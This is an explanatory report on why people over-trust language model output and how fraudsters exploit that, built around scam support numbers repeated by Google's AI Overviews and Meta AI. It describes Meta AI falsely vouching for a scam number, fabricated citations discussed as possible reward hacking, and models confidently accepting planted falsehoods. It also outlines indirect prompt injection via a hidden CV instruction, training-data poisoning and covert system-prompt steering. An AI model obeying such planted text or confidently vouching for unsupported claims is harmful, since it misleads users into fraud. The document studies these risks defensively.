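# Overreliance on language model output: confident wording, hallucination and manipulation

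## What overreliance, hallucination and manipulation are, and how they could combine

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a great deal of text and writes text in reply to questions. ChatGPT and the summaries above Google's search results both run on such models. The replies tend to read well whether or not they are right, and people often accept them more readily than their accuracy warrants, which is called overreliance. Overreliance does harm when the model is wrong by accident, and it might do more harm when someone has deliberately made the model wrong, because a fraudster could then profit from the reader's trust in the model.

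### One telephone number, four steps

In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the company's app, so he searched Google. According to his account in The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), the number he called appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's model writes above the search results. An impostor answered, offered to waive the shuttle fees, took his card details and got him to agree to pay $768. Two bogus charges appeared the next day. Rivlin cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

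The fraud had four steps. First, a false claim became available to the model. The Washington Post did not trace how this particular number got in, but says that fraudsters usually post on review sites and message boards that a number they control is a company's help line, and that after enough repetition Google may offer it to people who search. Second, the model included the claim in its output. The Post's reporter and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Third, Rivlin accepted the number as genuine and called it. Fourth, Rivlin acted on the claim by reading out a credit card number.

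The case has weaknesses as evidence. Rivlin is the only source for the claim that the number appeared in an AI Overview. The impostor was also persuasive. He knew the shuttle prices and the pickup points in Venice and had plausible explanations for the fees, so one case cannot show how much of the loss was due to the model's summary and how much to him. Reports of the loss also differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*, the entry for the case in a public catalogue of AI failures, records $768 in fraudulent charges, while the Post reports only that Rivlin agreed to pay that much.

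### The terms

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces without anyone having planted it. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, part of a list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of court cases that ChatGPT invented, which caused trouble in real proceedings. Ordinary error is a wider term that covers any wrong answer nobody intended.

Manipulation is deliberately steering a person or a model, by false or concealed means, towards a belief or an act that serves someone else. A fraudster who posts his own number on message boards manipulates the model and, through it, the traveller. The number is a planted falsehood, which is a false claim that someone deliberately puts where a model will read or repeat it.

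Overreliance is an error the reader makes by trusting a model more than its accuracy justifies. A lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up relies too much on the model. So does a lawyer who files a real case without checking, if the model invents cases often enough that he should have checked. Overreliance is a failure of calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, and gets ninety of them right, is well calibrated. A user who follows every answer from an assistant that is right seven times in ten is poorly calibrated, because he treats it as if it were always right.

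Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages into the model's input so that it can answer from them, as when a chatbot looks up train times before it replies. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, such as an assistant that reads an inbox and deletes the junk. An agent can act on a false claim without any person accepting the claim first. OWASP (2023), an earlier edition of the same list, uses the term "excessive agency" for giving such a system too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. An example is a mail assistant that can delete messages when it only needs to summarise them.

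### When a planted falsehood meets an invented detail

Hallucination and manipulation can occur in the same answer. Heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, which draws on a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes the case of Dave Gaudreau, a former member of Manitoba's provincial parliament. In 2024 he needed help moving Facebook to a new phone, searched for a support number and found one that he suspected was a scam. He asked Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, which replied that it was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and that Meta lists it as a contact. Meta offers its users no phone support. Gaudreau called the number, and the fraudsters talked him into installing an app and bought a $500 gift card through his PayPal account. PayPal later refunded the money.

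Fraudsters were using the number before Gaudreau typed it into the chat. The model seems to have made up the claim that Meta lists it, and Willison calls the reply a total hallucination. He is probably right, but neither account shows what text the model was drawing on, and a fraudster's web page could have made the same claim. If the model did invent the detail, it gave the fraudsters an endorsement they had not written.

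The hallucination can also come first, and a manipulator can then exploit it. OWASP describes a scenario in which attackers test popular coding assistants to learn which names of non-existent software packages the assistants keep suggesting. The attackers then publish malicious code under those names, and programmers who follow the suggestion install it. OWASP gives no count of victims.

### Doubting, checking and using

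Gaudreau doubted the number, checked it and used it anyway, so it would be odd to call him simply too trusting. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate three things that they find research often conflates. Skepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more sources. Reliance is using the response in a decision.

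Doubt, verification and avoiding harm do not always go together. Rivlin was suspicious of some oddities, including an unfamiliar company name on the card charge, but he cancelled the card only after the bogus charges arrived the next day. Gaudreau checked a search result by asking a chatbot, but then had nothing to check the chatbot against. Verification in the strict sense means consulting something other than the model that gave the answer. A hurried person may also use a correct answer without doubting or checking it and come to no harm.

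Studies can measure whether people doubt a model's output, check it or use it. Surveys of whether people trust chatbots measure something close to doubt. Logs of clicks on source links measure checking, or at least the start of it. Only a record of what people finally answer, buy or do measures use. A manipulator needs people to use the output, so high skepticism in a survey is weak evidence of safety.

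### Why a sensible reader might defer

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had described automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice instead of looking for oneself. The early work on it came from aviation. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to announce, which researchers call omission errors. They also made commission errors, following the aid's advice when it was wrong and their other instruments contradicted it. Ringing a fraudulent number because a summary displays it is a commission error. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a literature review that has not gone through peer review, reports that the same deference distorts medical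 diagnosis when clinicians accept AI output without scrutinizing it themselves.

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information, and people tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, also in 1999, showed people short statements that placed a town in a country, printed in colours that stood out well or badly from the background. People judged the legible statements true slightly more often. It is reasonable to infer that smooth sentences and tidy paragraphs have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this, because it varied only how easy the print was to see.

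*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* describes an operations manager who writes an email in Hebrew, has a language model translate it into Thai, and sends the result. He cannot read Thai and has no reliable way of knowing whether the tone or even the meaning survived, yet the polished output makes checking seem almost unnecessary. This is only an anecdote about a friend of the author, but it shows how fluent output could discourage checking even by someone who might well admit, if asked, that the translation could be wrong.

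People may trust advice because it comes from a machine (automation bias) or because it reads smoothly (fluency). An experimenter can test these effects separately by changing only the stated source of a text or only how smoothly it reads. Neither effect depends on whether a falsehood is deliberate, so these two effects alone would suggest that people believe planted falsehoods about as often as equally fluent accidental ones.

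### Where a manipulator gets in

A manipulator's falsehood can enter the chat through the user's own question. Gaudreau typed the fraudsters' number into the chat himself, and the model only had to agree. Users who ask such questions usually don't know that they contain a falsehood. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* argues that people tend to phrase questions to suit what they already believe, so a manipulator who has partly persuaded someone can count on that person to ask leading questions.

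People can also manipulate a model's output through the material it retrieves. The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested this by publishing an article about the best hot dog eaters among technology reporters on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He cited a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims to anyone who asked. Companies need no more skill to promote their products this way. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant whom Futurism quotes from the BBC's report, explains that a company can publish a list of the year's best waterproof shoes with its own brand at the top and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite the page.

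Retrieved text can contain instructions as well as claims. OWASP calls this indirect prompt injection. In its example, a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling the model to describe him as an excellent candidate, and the recruiter who asks for a summary reads that he is one. The instruction can be invisible to a human reader, and it works because models do not keep instructions separate from outside data.

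A manipulator can also target the model itself, through its training or its standing instructions. OWASP describes a competitor who writes false documents for a model's training data so that the model later repeats the falsehoods to customers. The company that deploys an assistant has an easier route because it writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and the user normally does not see. A shop could tell its assistant to steer buyers towards the more expensive brand without revealing why. A falsehood in one person's question misleads one person, a planted web page can mislead everyone who asks about its subject, and an altered model can mislead all its users.

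Readers will find it hard to tell whether a model is repeating a falsehood, following a command or hallucinating, because all three can produce the same confident prose. Nothing in the sentence that reassured Gaudreau showed which of them it was. A model's wording can sometimes carry a warning, though. Futurism reports that the chatbots sometimes noted that Germain's claims might be a joke, and that Anthropic's model Claude was not fooled by them. Germain then added a line to his page saying that it was not satire, which seemed to stop the caveats. So the person who planted a claim may also be able to get rid of the warnings about it.

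### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

Nearly 500 experts took part in making OWASP's 2023 list of security risks in products built on language models. The contributors wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten, with Overreliance in ninth place. According to that entry, *LLM09*, the danger arises when a model gives wrong information "in an authoritative manner" and people or systems trust it without confirmation. In one of the entry's scenarios, a news organisation relies heavily on a model to write its articles, and a malicious actor exploits this by feeding the model misleading information, which the organisation then spreads.

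The 2025 edition renamed the entry Misinformation, and it rose to seventh place in the 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Manjesh S., in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, a commentary for the security company HackerOne, reads the renaming as a shift of focus from the user's dependence to the model's production of false statements. The 2025 text still lists overreliance as a related issue that "exacerbates the impact of misinformation". This is plausible, but OWASP gives no data for it, and it covers two claims. One is that unchecked errors do more damage than checked ones, which is close to a truism. The other is that a planted falsehood gains force by passing through a language model, which is a causal claim that could be false.

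Testing for amplification means measuring how much more damage, if any, the same planted falsehood does because a model words it confidently, adds invented detail to it or acts on it unchecked. The scam that caught Rivlin is older than AI Overviews, and fraudulent numbers in ordinary search results fooled people too. If half of all readers believed a planted number in a model's answer, that would show they are vulnerable. It would show amplification only if fewer would have believed or acted on the number without one of those three factors. A model could also reduce the damage, for example by flagging a planted claim as a probable joke.

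## Theory: why models guess with confidence, and when that would help a manipulator

A model's confident wording can help a fraudster only if the model has poor grounds for it. This is often the case, and the best-known explanation is that models are like students taking an exam.

### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most popular benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule rewards guessing. If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, giving that answer scores p points on average, while declining to answer scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if it is only one in a hundred. Retrieval does not change this, because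 when the search finds nothing reliable, a guess still scores higher on average than declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its grading guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

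Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to announce the charge in the question. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence below which the model should stay silent. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 0.3 chance of being right can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it answers and 0 if it does not, so it should suspend judgment. At a chance of 0.8 it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from a chance of two-thirds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that the journal Nature published, use 3.)

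The same calculation applies to a planted falsehood. Suppose the only support a model can find for a cruise line's phone number is one message-board post, and such posts are right 30% of the time. The model scores best by giving the number under the usual rule, but by saying it does not know under the penalty of 3. If a fraudster posts the number in enough places, its apparent chance of being right may rise to 90%, and the model then scores best by giving it under either rule. Penalties for wrong answers should therefore protect readers mainly from planted claims that have little apparent support.

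### Where the false answers come from

The exam argument explains why a model guesses instead of giving no answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains why those guesses are so often false. It shows mathematically that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

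The proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a large collection. Suppose that everything in the collection is true. Now imagine an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, where half of the statements come from the collection and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. A model that seldom generated errors would also be a good sorter, so if the sorting is hard, the model must generate errors often. In symbols,

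error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about half a per cent. If the collection never mentions someone's birthday, the sorter has no pattern to use. Its error rate can then approach one half, which brings the lower limit on the model's own error rate close to 100 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb: if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the collection appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is an estimate of the share the model has never seen. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

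A small firm's phone number may be as poorly documented as an obscure person's birthday. If so, when a fraudster posts a false number, there is little true text to counter it. This is an inference from the theory, which assumes error-free training text and so does not cover manipulation. Kalai and colleagues note that models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, but do not analyze this formally.

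### Do benchmarks really make models guess?

Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Yet Kalai and colleagues report in the Nature article that o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

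They also tried a simple remedy on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so all four models lost accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 49 to 42 per cent. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the same remedy raised every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who wants to top an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason to leave the remedy out. The experiment does not show that rankings caused the models' guessing, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the work, claims only that hallucinations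 persist "partly" because of evaluation, and says that evaluations do not directly cause them.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the exam explanation. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind current language models, which continues patterns in text and cannot detect when those patterns no longer match the world. On this view, rewarding a model for declining to answer would not help, because it cannot detect when it lacks the relevant knowledge. As evidence, they report that their "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, prevented every false answer in their tests.

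The oracle's success does not settle the question, because an outside check can work even if incentives also play a part. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know" as one more pattern of text. The dispute is over whether it can learn when to write it, and the Nature experiment suggests that current models can to some extent. All four declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. Ackermann and Emanuilov are probably wrong that models have no usable signal of their own uncertainty, and right that the signal is poor.

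### Raters who like certainty

Exam scoring explains why a model answers at all, but not why it sounds so sure, since "it may be 7 March" scores the same as "it is 7 March". The confident wording might come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use after pretraining. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. If the raters cannot tell which answer is right and prefer the one that sounds certain, the training rewards sounding certain.

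*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeats this explanation from earlier work by Zhou and others, who also suggested another possible cause, the way people write on the question-and-answer forums that models learn from. The explanation is a conjecture, with some support from OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Other things also changed in that stage, so the charts cannot show how much of the decline came from the raters' preference for certainty.

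*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined references to works that do not exist, a form of false assurance that is easier to count. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent in models fresh from pretraining and 56.7 per cent in those with later training. Naboulsi then built an artificial rater that was given surface features of the citations but not whether the works existed. It preferred the output of the further-trained models 86 per cent of the time, and the feature it rewarded was the number of citations.

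So a rater who never checks would favour the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi does not claim that such ratings caused the fabrication. Before seeing any data, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. The further-trained models may instead have been better at following instructions, including the instruction to supply sources. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed with it.

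Human ratings may not always push models towards false certainty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) uses game theory to model people choosing between competing answers. In its model, comparison can keep a well-informed system truthful when evaluators are trying to find out which system is better informed. The result changes in extensions of the model, where the extent to which hallucinations flatter the evaluator depends on how the evaluation works. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which human feedback shifted confidence in different ways, depending on the data and the goal of the training. Kalai and colleagues add that such training has reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters probably reward true answers when they know or look up the facts, and confident ones otherwise.

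### When checking is worth the trouble

The reader of a finished answer has the same choice as the rater. Checking takes effort, and a reader who wants to keep losses down should check only when

perceived chance of error × loss from acting on an error > cost of checking

If a reader loses 100 by acting on a wrong answer and 5 by checking, the threshold for checking is a 5 per cent chance of error. A reader who thinks the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time expects to lose 2 by not checking and can sensibly skip it, but at 20 per cent the expected loss is 20 and the reader should check. This assumes that a check catches every error. If it caught only half, checking would be worth half as much and the threshold would double to 10 per cent.

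Rivlin agreed to pay the cruise line impostor $768. If looking up the number on the company's own site would have taken $5 worth of his time, checking was worthwhile as long as he thought more than about 1 in 150 such numbers were fraudulent.

The loss depends on why the answer is wrong. A phone number that is wrong by accident might cost a wasted call, say $1. If 2 per cent of numbers are wrong by accident and 1 per cent are planted, the expected loss is 2 cents from accidents and $7.68 from fraud. A reader who has seen only accidental errors would see no point in spending $5 on a check. Manipulators can choose the questions on which a false answer pays them most, so a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the risk on those questions.

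### What assured wording tells a reader

A reader may also judge from an answer's wording how likely it is to be wrong. Confident wording is evidence of truth only if it is more common in true answers than in false ones. If 80 of 100 answers are true, and 95 per cent of both the true and the false answers sound confident, the reader sees 76 true and 19 false answers in confident wording. Of those 95 confident answers, 80 per cent are true, the same share as among all 100.

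If only 40 per cent of the false answers sound assured, the reader sees 76 true and 8 false assured answers, so about 90 per cent of the assured answers are true. Hedging is informative too, because only 4 of the 16 hedged answers, or a quarter, are true.

Some models sound almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. When Rathi and colleagues prompted models to say how sure they were, two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however strongly they worded their answers, while GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong. Stated percentages can be just as uninformative. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave much the same confidence however well they did. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence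 rose with accuracy across eleven models but was too high, averaging 88 per cent when 79 per cent of answers were right.

A reader who takes confident wording as a sign of accuracy when it isn't one will rely on the model too much, for example by putting the chance that a claim is true at 90 per cent when it is 80. Finding out how often real readers make this mistake requires experiments.

Informative wording can also help a manipulator. Suppose a reader loses 10 by checking an answer and still loses 100 by missing an error, so that checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10 per cent. A reader who learns nothing from the wording faces a 20 per cent chance of error, so checks everything and catches every falsehood, planted or not. With informative wording, the chance of error in an assured answer is 9.5 per cent, so the reader checks only the hedged answers. This is sensible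 for ordinary errors, because the reader loses 960 by checking the 16 hedged answers and missing 8 errors, but would lose 1,000 by checking all 100. But if the model words planted claims as it words true ones, perhaps because a retrieved page seems to support them, 95 per cent of the planted claims sound assured and reach the reader unchecked. The manipulator gains because the wording accurately reflects the model's confidence, which is misplaced for the planted claims.

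### When a more accurate model lets more through

Trust that a model has earned can have the same effect even if wording plays no part. The invented figures below illustrate this with two models and their readers.

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors per 100 answers | 20 | 2 |
| Share of answers that readers check | 50% | 5% |
| Ordinary errors that get through, per 100 answers | 10 | 1.9 |
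| Share of planted falsehoods that get through | 50% | 95% |

Readers of the more accurate model suffer about a fifth as many ordinary errors, but a fraudster who gets a false number into its answers is almost twice as likely to succeed. Whether readers are worse off overall depends on how common planted falsehoods are and how much damage they do. If each does as much damage as an ordinary error, the less accurate model is safer only when there are more than 18 planted falsehoods for every 100 other answers, which would be a very high rate. If each does 18 times as much damage, the two models are equally harmful at one per 100, and a stolen card number does more than 18 times as much damage as a wasted call.

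The example assumes that checks always succeed, but Gaudreau's failed because Meta AI wrongly confirmed the number. If checks caught only 60 per cent of planted falsehoods, 70 per cent would get past readers of the less accurate model and 97 per cent past readers of the more accurate one. The difference would shrink from 45 percentage points to 27, and to zero if checks caught none.

It also assumes that readers check less as accuracy rises. The checking rule gives them a reason to check less, but people may keep checking out of habit or because their employer insists. If they still checked half of the more accurate model's answers, one ordinary error per 100 answers and half of the planted falsehoods would get through, and the more accurate model would be at least as safe in every respect. Readers might also use their few checks on payments and phone numbers, where a manipulator has most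 to gain.

Finally, both models repeat planted claims equally often in the example. A more accurate model might be better at spotting them, but to cancel out the drop in checking, it would need to reject about 47 per cent of the planted claims that the weaker model repeats.

### Amplification as an interaction

In statistics, two factors interact when the size of one factor's effect depends on the other. Amplification is an interaction in this sense. The effect of a planted falsehood is the increase in wrong acts it causes, and amplification is how much confident wording, invented detail or unchecked action adds to that effect.

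Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time when nobody interferes and always wrong when someone has planted a falsehood. Suppose also that readers follow 30 per cent of false answers when the wording is plain and 50 per cent when it is confident.

| Wording | Wrong acts, nothing planted | Wrong acts, falsehood planted | Effect of planting |
|---|---|---|---|
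| Plain | 6% | 30% | 24 points |
| Assured | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The amplification is 40 − 24 = 16 percentage points. The readers in this example treat planted and accidental falsehoods alike, so amplification can occur even when readers are no more susceptible to planted ones. If confident wording had instead raised the rate of wrong acts by 4 points in both columns, it would have done harm without making the planted falsehood more effective.

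Accuracy is not one of the three features in the definition. People may check a more accurate model less, and a planted falsehood will then do more damage however the model words it. A study that compares an old, hesitant model with a new, fluent one would mix the effect of accuracy with the effect of wording. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to show people the same claim in different words.

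The theory makes several predictions that data could refute:

- Readers follow a planted falsehood more often in assured wording than in plain wording. If they follow it equally often, wording does not amplify.
- An invented detail, such as Meta AI's claim that Meta itself lists the number, wins more acceptance than the bare falsehood. Readers might instead find the extra detail suspicious or easier to check.
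- Models state planted claims about as confidently as true ones. If they hedge planted claims more, the wording works as a warning, and the amplification could be negative.
- Readers check less as a model becomes more accurate, even on questions where a manipulator stands to gain. If they keep checking those, the more accurate model gives the manipulator no advantage.
- A planted falsehood does more damage through an agent that acts alone than through one that needs a person's approval, and the difference is larger than for the agent's ordinary errors. If people approve nearly everything put in front of them, removing the approval step will change little.

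## Tests of models: what they do with false or planted input

A planted falsehood can mislead a model's readers only if the model passes it on. To test whether models do so, researchers have put false details into questions, repeated false statements and planted false documents. Models also make many errors without planted input, and those errors are the baseline for judging the test results.

### Errors and confidence without manipulation

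Kalai and colleagues' Nature experiment gives a rough idea of how often recent models answer wrongly instead of declining. All four models scored below zero on SimpleQA when a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one gained. A score below zero requires more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, so more than a quarter of the answers these models gave were wrong. OpenAI picked hard questions for SimpleQA, so the error rate on everyday questions is surely lower.

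A model's stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions. Michael and colleagues, who found an average gap of nine points between confidence and accuracy, also built a test called LifeEval to see how the gap changes with difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It then guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables supply the real chance. On average, models claimed a 34.2 per cent chance of being within one year, when the real chance was 9.6 per cent, and an 80.5 per cent chance of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92 per cent.

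Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average confidence of 53.5 per cent almost matched their average score of 54.2 per cent, while ordinary chat models averaged 66.5 per cent confidence and scored 52.8. The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well be better calibrated. The test is also limited because it asked for a number, which chatbots seldom volunteer, and left out 54 replies with wording like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", for which it had no scoring rule. Those replies might have been the most useful to a doubtful reader.

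HaluEval, another of the question sets, is closer to what Gaudreau asked of Meta AI. The models received ready-made answers, about half of them false, and had to state how likely each was to be correct. They were overconfident here too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* suggests that chatbots now make fewer errors but word the remaining ones just as smoothly. That is plausible, though the article relies on expert opinion and gives no error rates.

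### Repetition, invented support and lost warnings

A chatbot that finds a fraudster's phone number can repeat it, which shows the number to more people but adds nothing to the claim on the original message board. The chatbot can also invent support for the number, as Meta AI seems to have done when it told Gaudreau that Meta lists it. And its answer can leave out signs that would have made a reader distrust the original page, such as clumsy spelling or an unfamiliar website. Invented support and missing warning signs could both make a falsehood more persuasive, so they matter more for amplification than repetition does.

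These tests examine the text a model writes in response to false or planted input. They do not show whether anyone would believe that text, because nobody in the tests reads the answers and decides what to do. A model could repeat every planted falsehood and still deceive no one if its readers checked the answers or ignored them.

### A false detail in the question

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether chatbots would detect made-up medical terms. They wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, and gave them to the models first without comment and then with a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the study used 300 cases and six models, and that without the reminder models treated the invented detail as real in up to 83 per cent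 of cases. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the models often confidently explained the invented condition or its treatment.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that models add invented support. A patient who types in a quack's made-up diagnosis could get back a description of symptoms and treatments that the quack never mentioned. But 83 per cent is the worst result, and it counts answers that merely accepted the term together with those that elaborated on it, so invented support alone may have been much rarer.

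*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review of similar tests, classes the study as not mimicking real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. That objection would be fair if the question were how often a doctor's ordinary notes mislead a model, but it is weak here because manipulators also misrepresent things intentionally.

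Omar and colleagues published a larger study in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, this time with false claims about real conditions. Physicians took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The researchers also used common health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, probably the final paper's figures.

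The basic prompt asked the models to point out anything medically wrong, an instruction chatbots don't normally get. They still accepted nearly a third of the false claims overall and close to half of those in discharge notes. They accepted only 9 per cent of the Reddit claims, according to Science-Based Medicine, which attributes the difference to the posts' casual style. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, also thinks these models respond more to a claim's wording than to its truth.

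The hospital notes and the Reddit posts contained different falsehoods, so comparing them does not establish that an official tone makes models more likely to accept a falsehood. Physicians had made up the recommendations in the notes, while the Reddit claims were common myths that many web pages refute. Models may have rejected the myths because the claims were familiar. Better evidence comes from the prompts that presented the same claim with different rhetoric. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt appealed to authority, and much less often, about one time in eight, when it appealed to popularity. An official tone therefore does seem to make models more likely to accept a falsehood, but the effect is probably smaller than the gap between the results for hospital notes and Reddit posts.

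The grammar of a question can also affect the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a test of Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts. Each fact was paired with a falsehood phrased in five ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, or 23 per cent. Eighteen of those errors came from prompts that presupposed the falsehood, as in "since Sydney became Australia's capital", and only three from prompts that presented it as a premise. Because each fact appeared in every phrasing, differences between the facts cannot explain this difference in errors. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

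In 25 of the 29 errors, the researchers could read the true answer in the model's internal activity while it was writing the false one, so the model usually had the information and failed to use it. This was one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a fraud victim who already believes a support number is genuine is unlikely to get a correction, because they will ask what documents to have ready for the call. Gaudreau, by contrast, asked directly whether the number was genuine.

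### A falsehood repeated many times

Fraudsters post their phone numbers on many message boards, and people tend to rate a statement as truer once they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found in 2023 that an early OpenAI model also rated repeated statements as truer, but not as more interesting or important. The 2026 paper's subtitle describes the effects of repetition as dependent on the model.

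Fastowski and Kasneci tested how repeating a false statement affects models' factual answers in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024). They placed the statement before a question one, two, five or ten times. The table gives the share of questions each model then answered correctly.

| Times the falsehood appeared | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
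| 0 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 52% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 71% | 59% | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 69% | 58% | 27% | 16% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the first two appearances. The prompt's wording also mattered. With a second version, GPT-4o still answered 81 per cent of questions correctly after ten appearances.

A single false statement could raise the models' uncertainty, but repeating the statement lowered it. A less uncertain model may hedge less, so readers could lose a warning that the claim is doubtful. The result is also some evidence against the hope that models will state planted claims less confidently than true ones. However, the experiment did not test whether the models' wording became more confident, and readers see only the wording.

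Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied longer conversations in a 2026 Scientific Reports paper. They presented models with 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some of them up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but affirmed 18 after 50 repetitions, Financial Express reports. In 34 of 100 sequences, it rejected a claim, affirmed it and then rejected it again.

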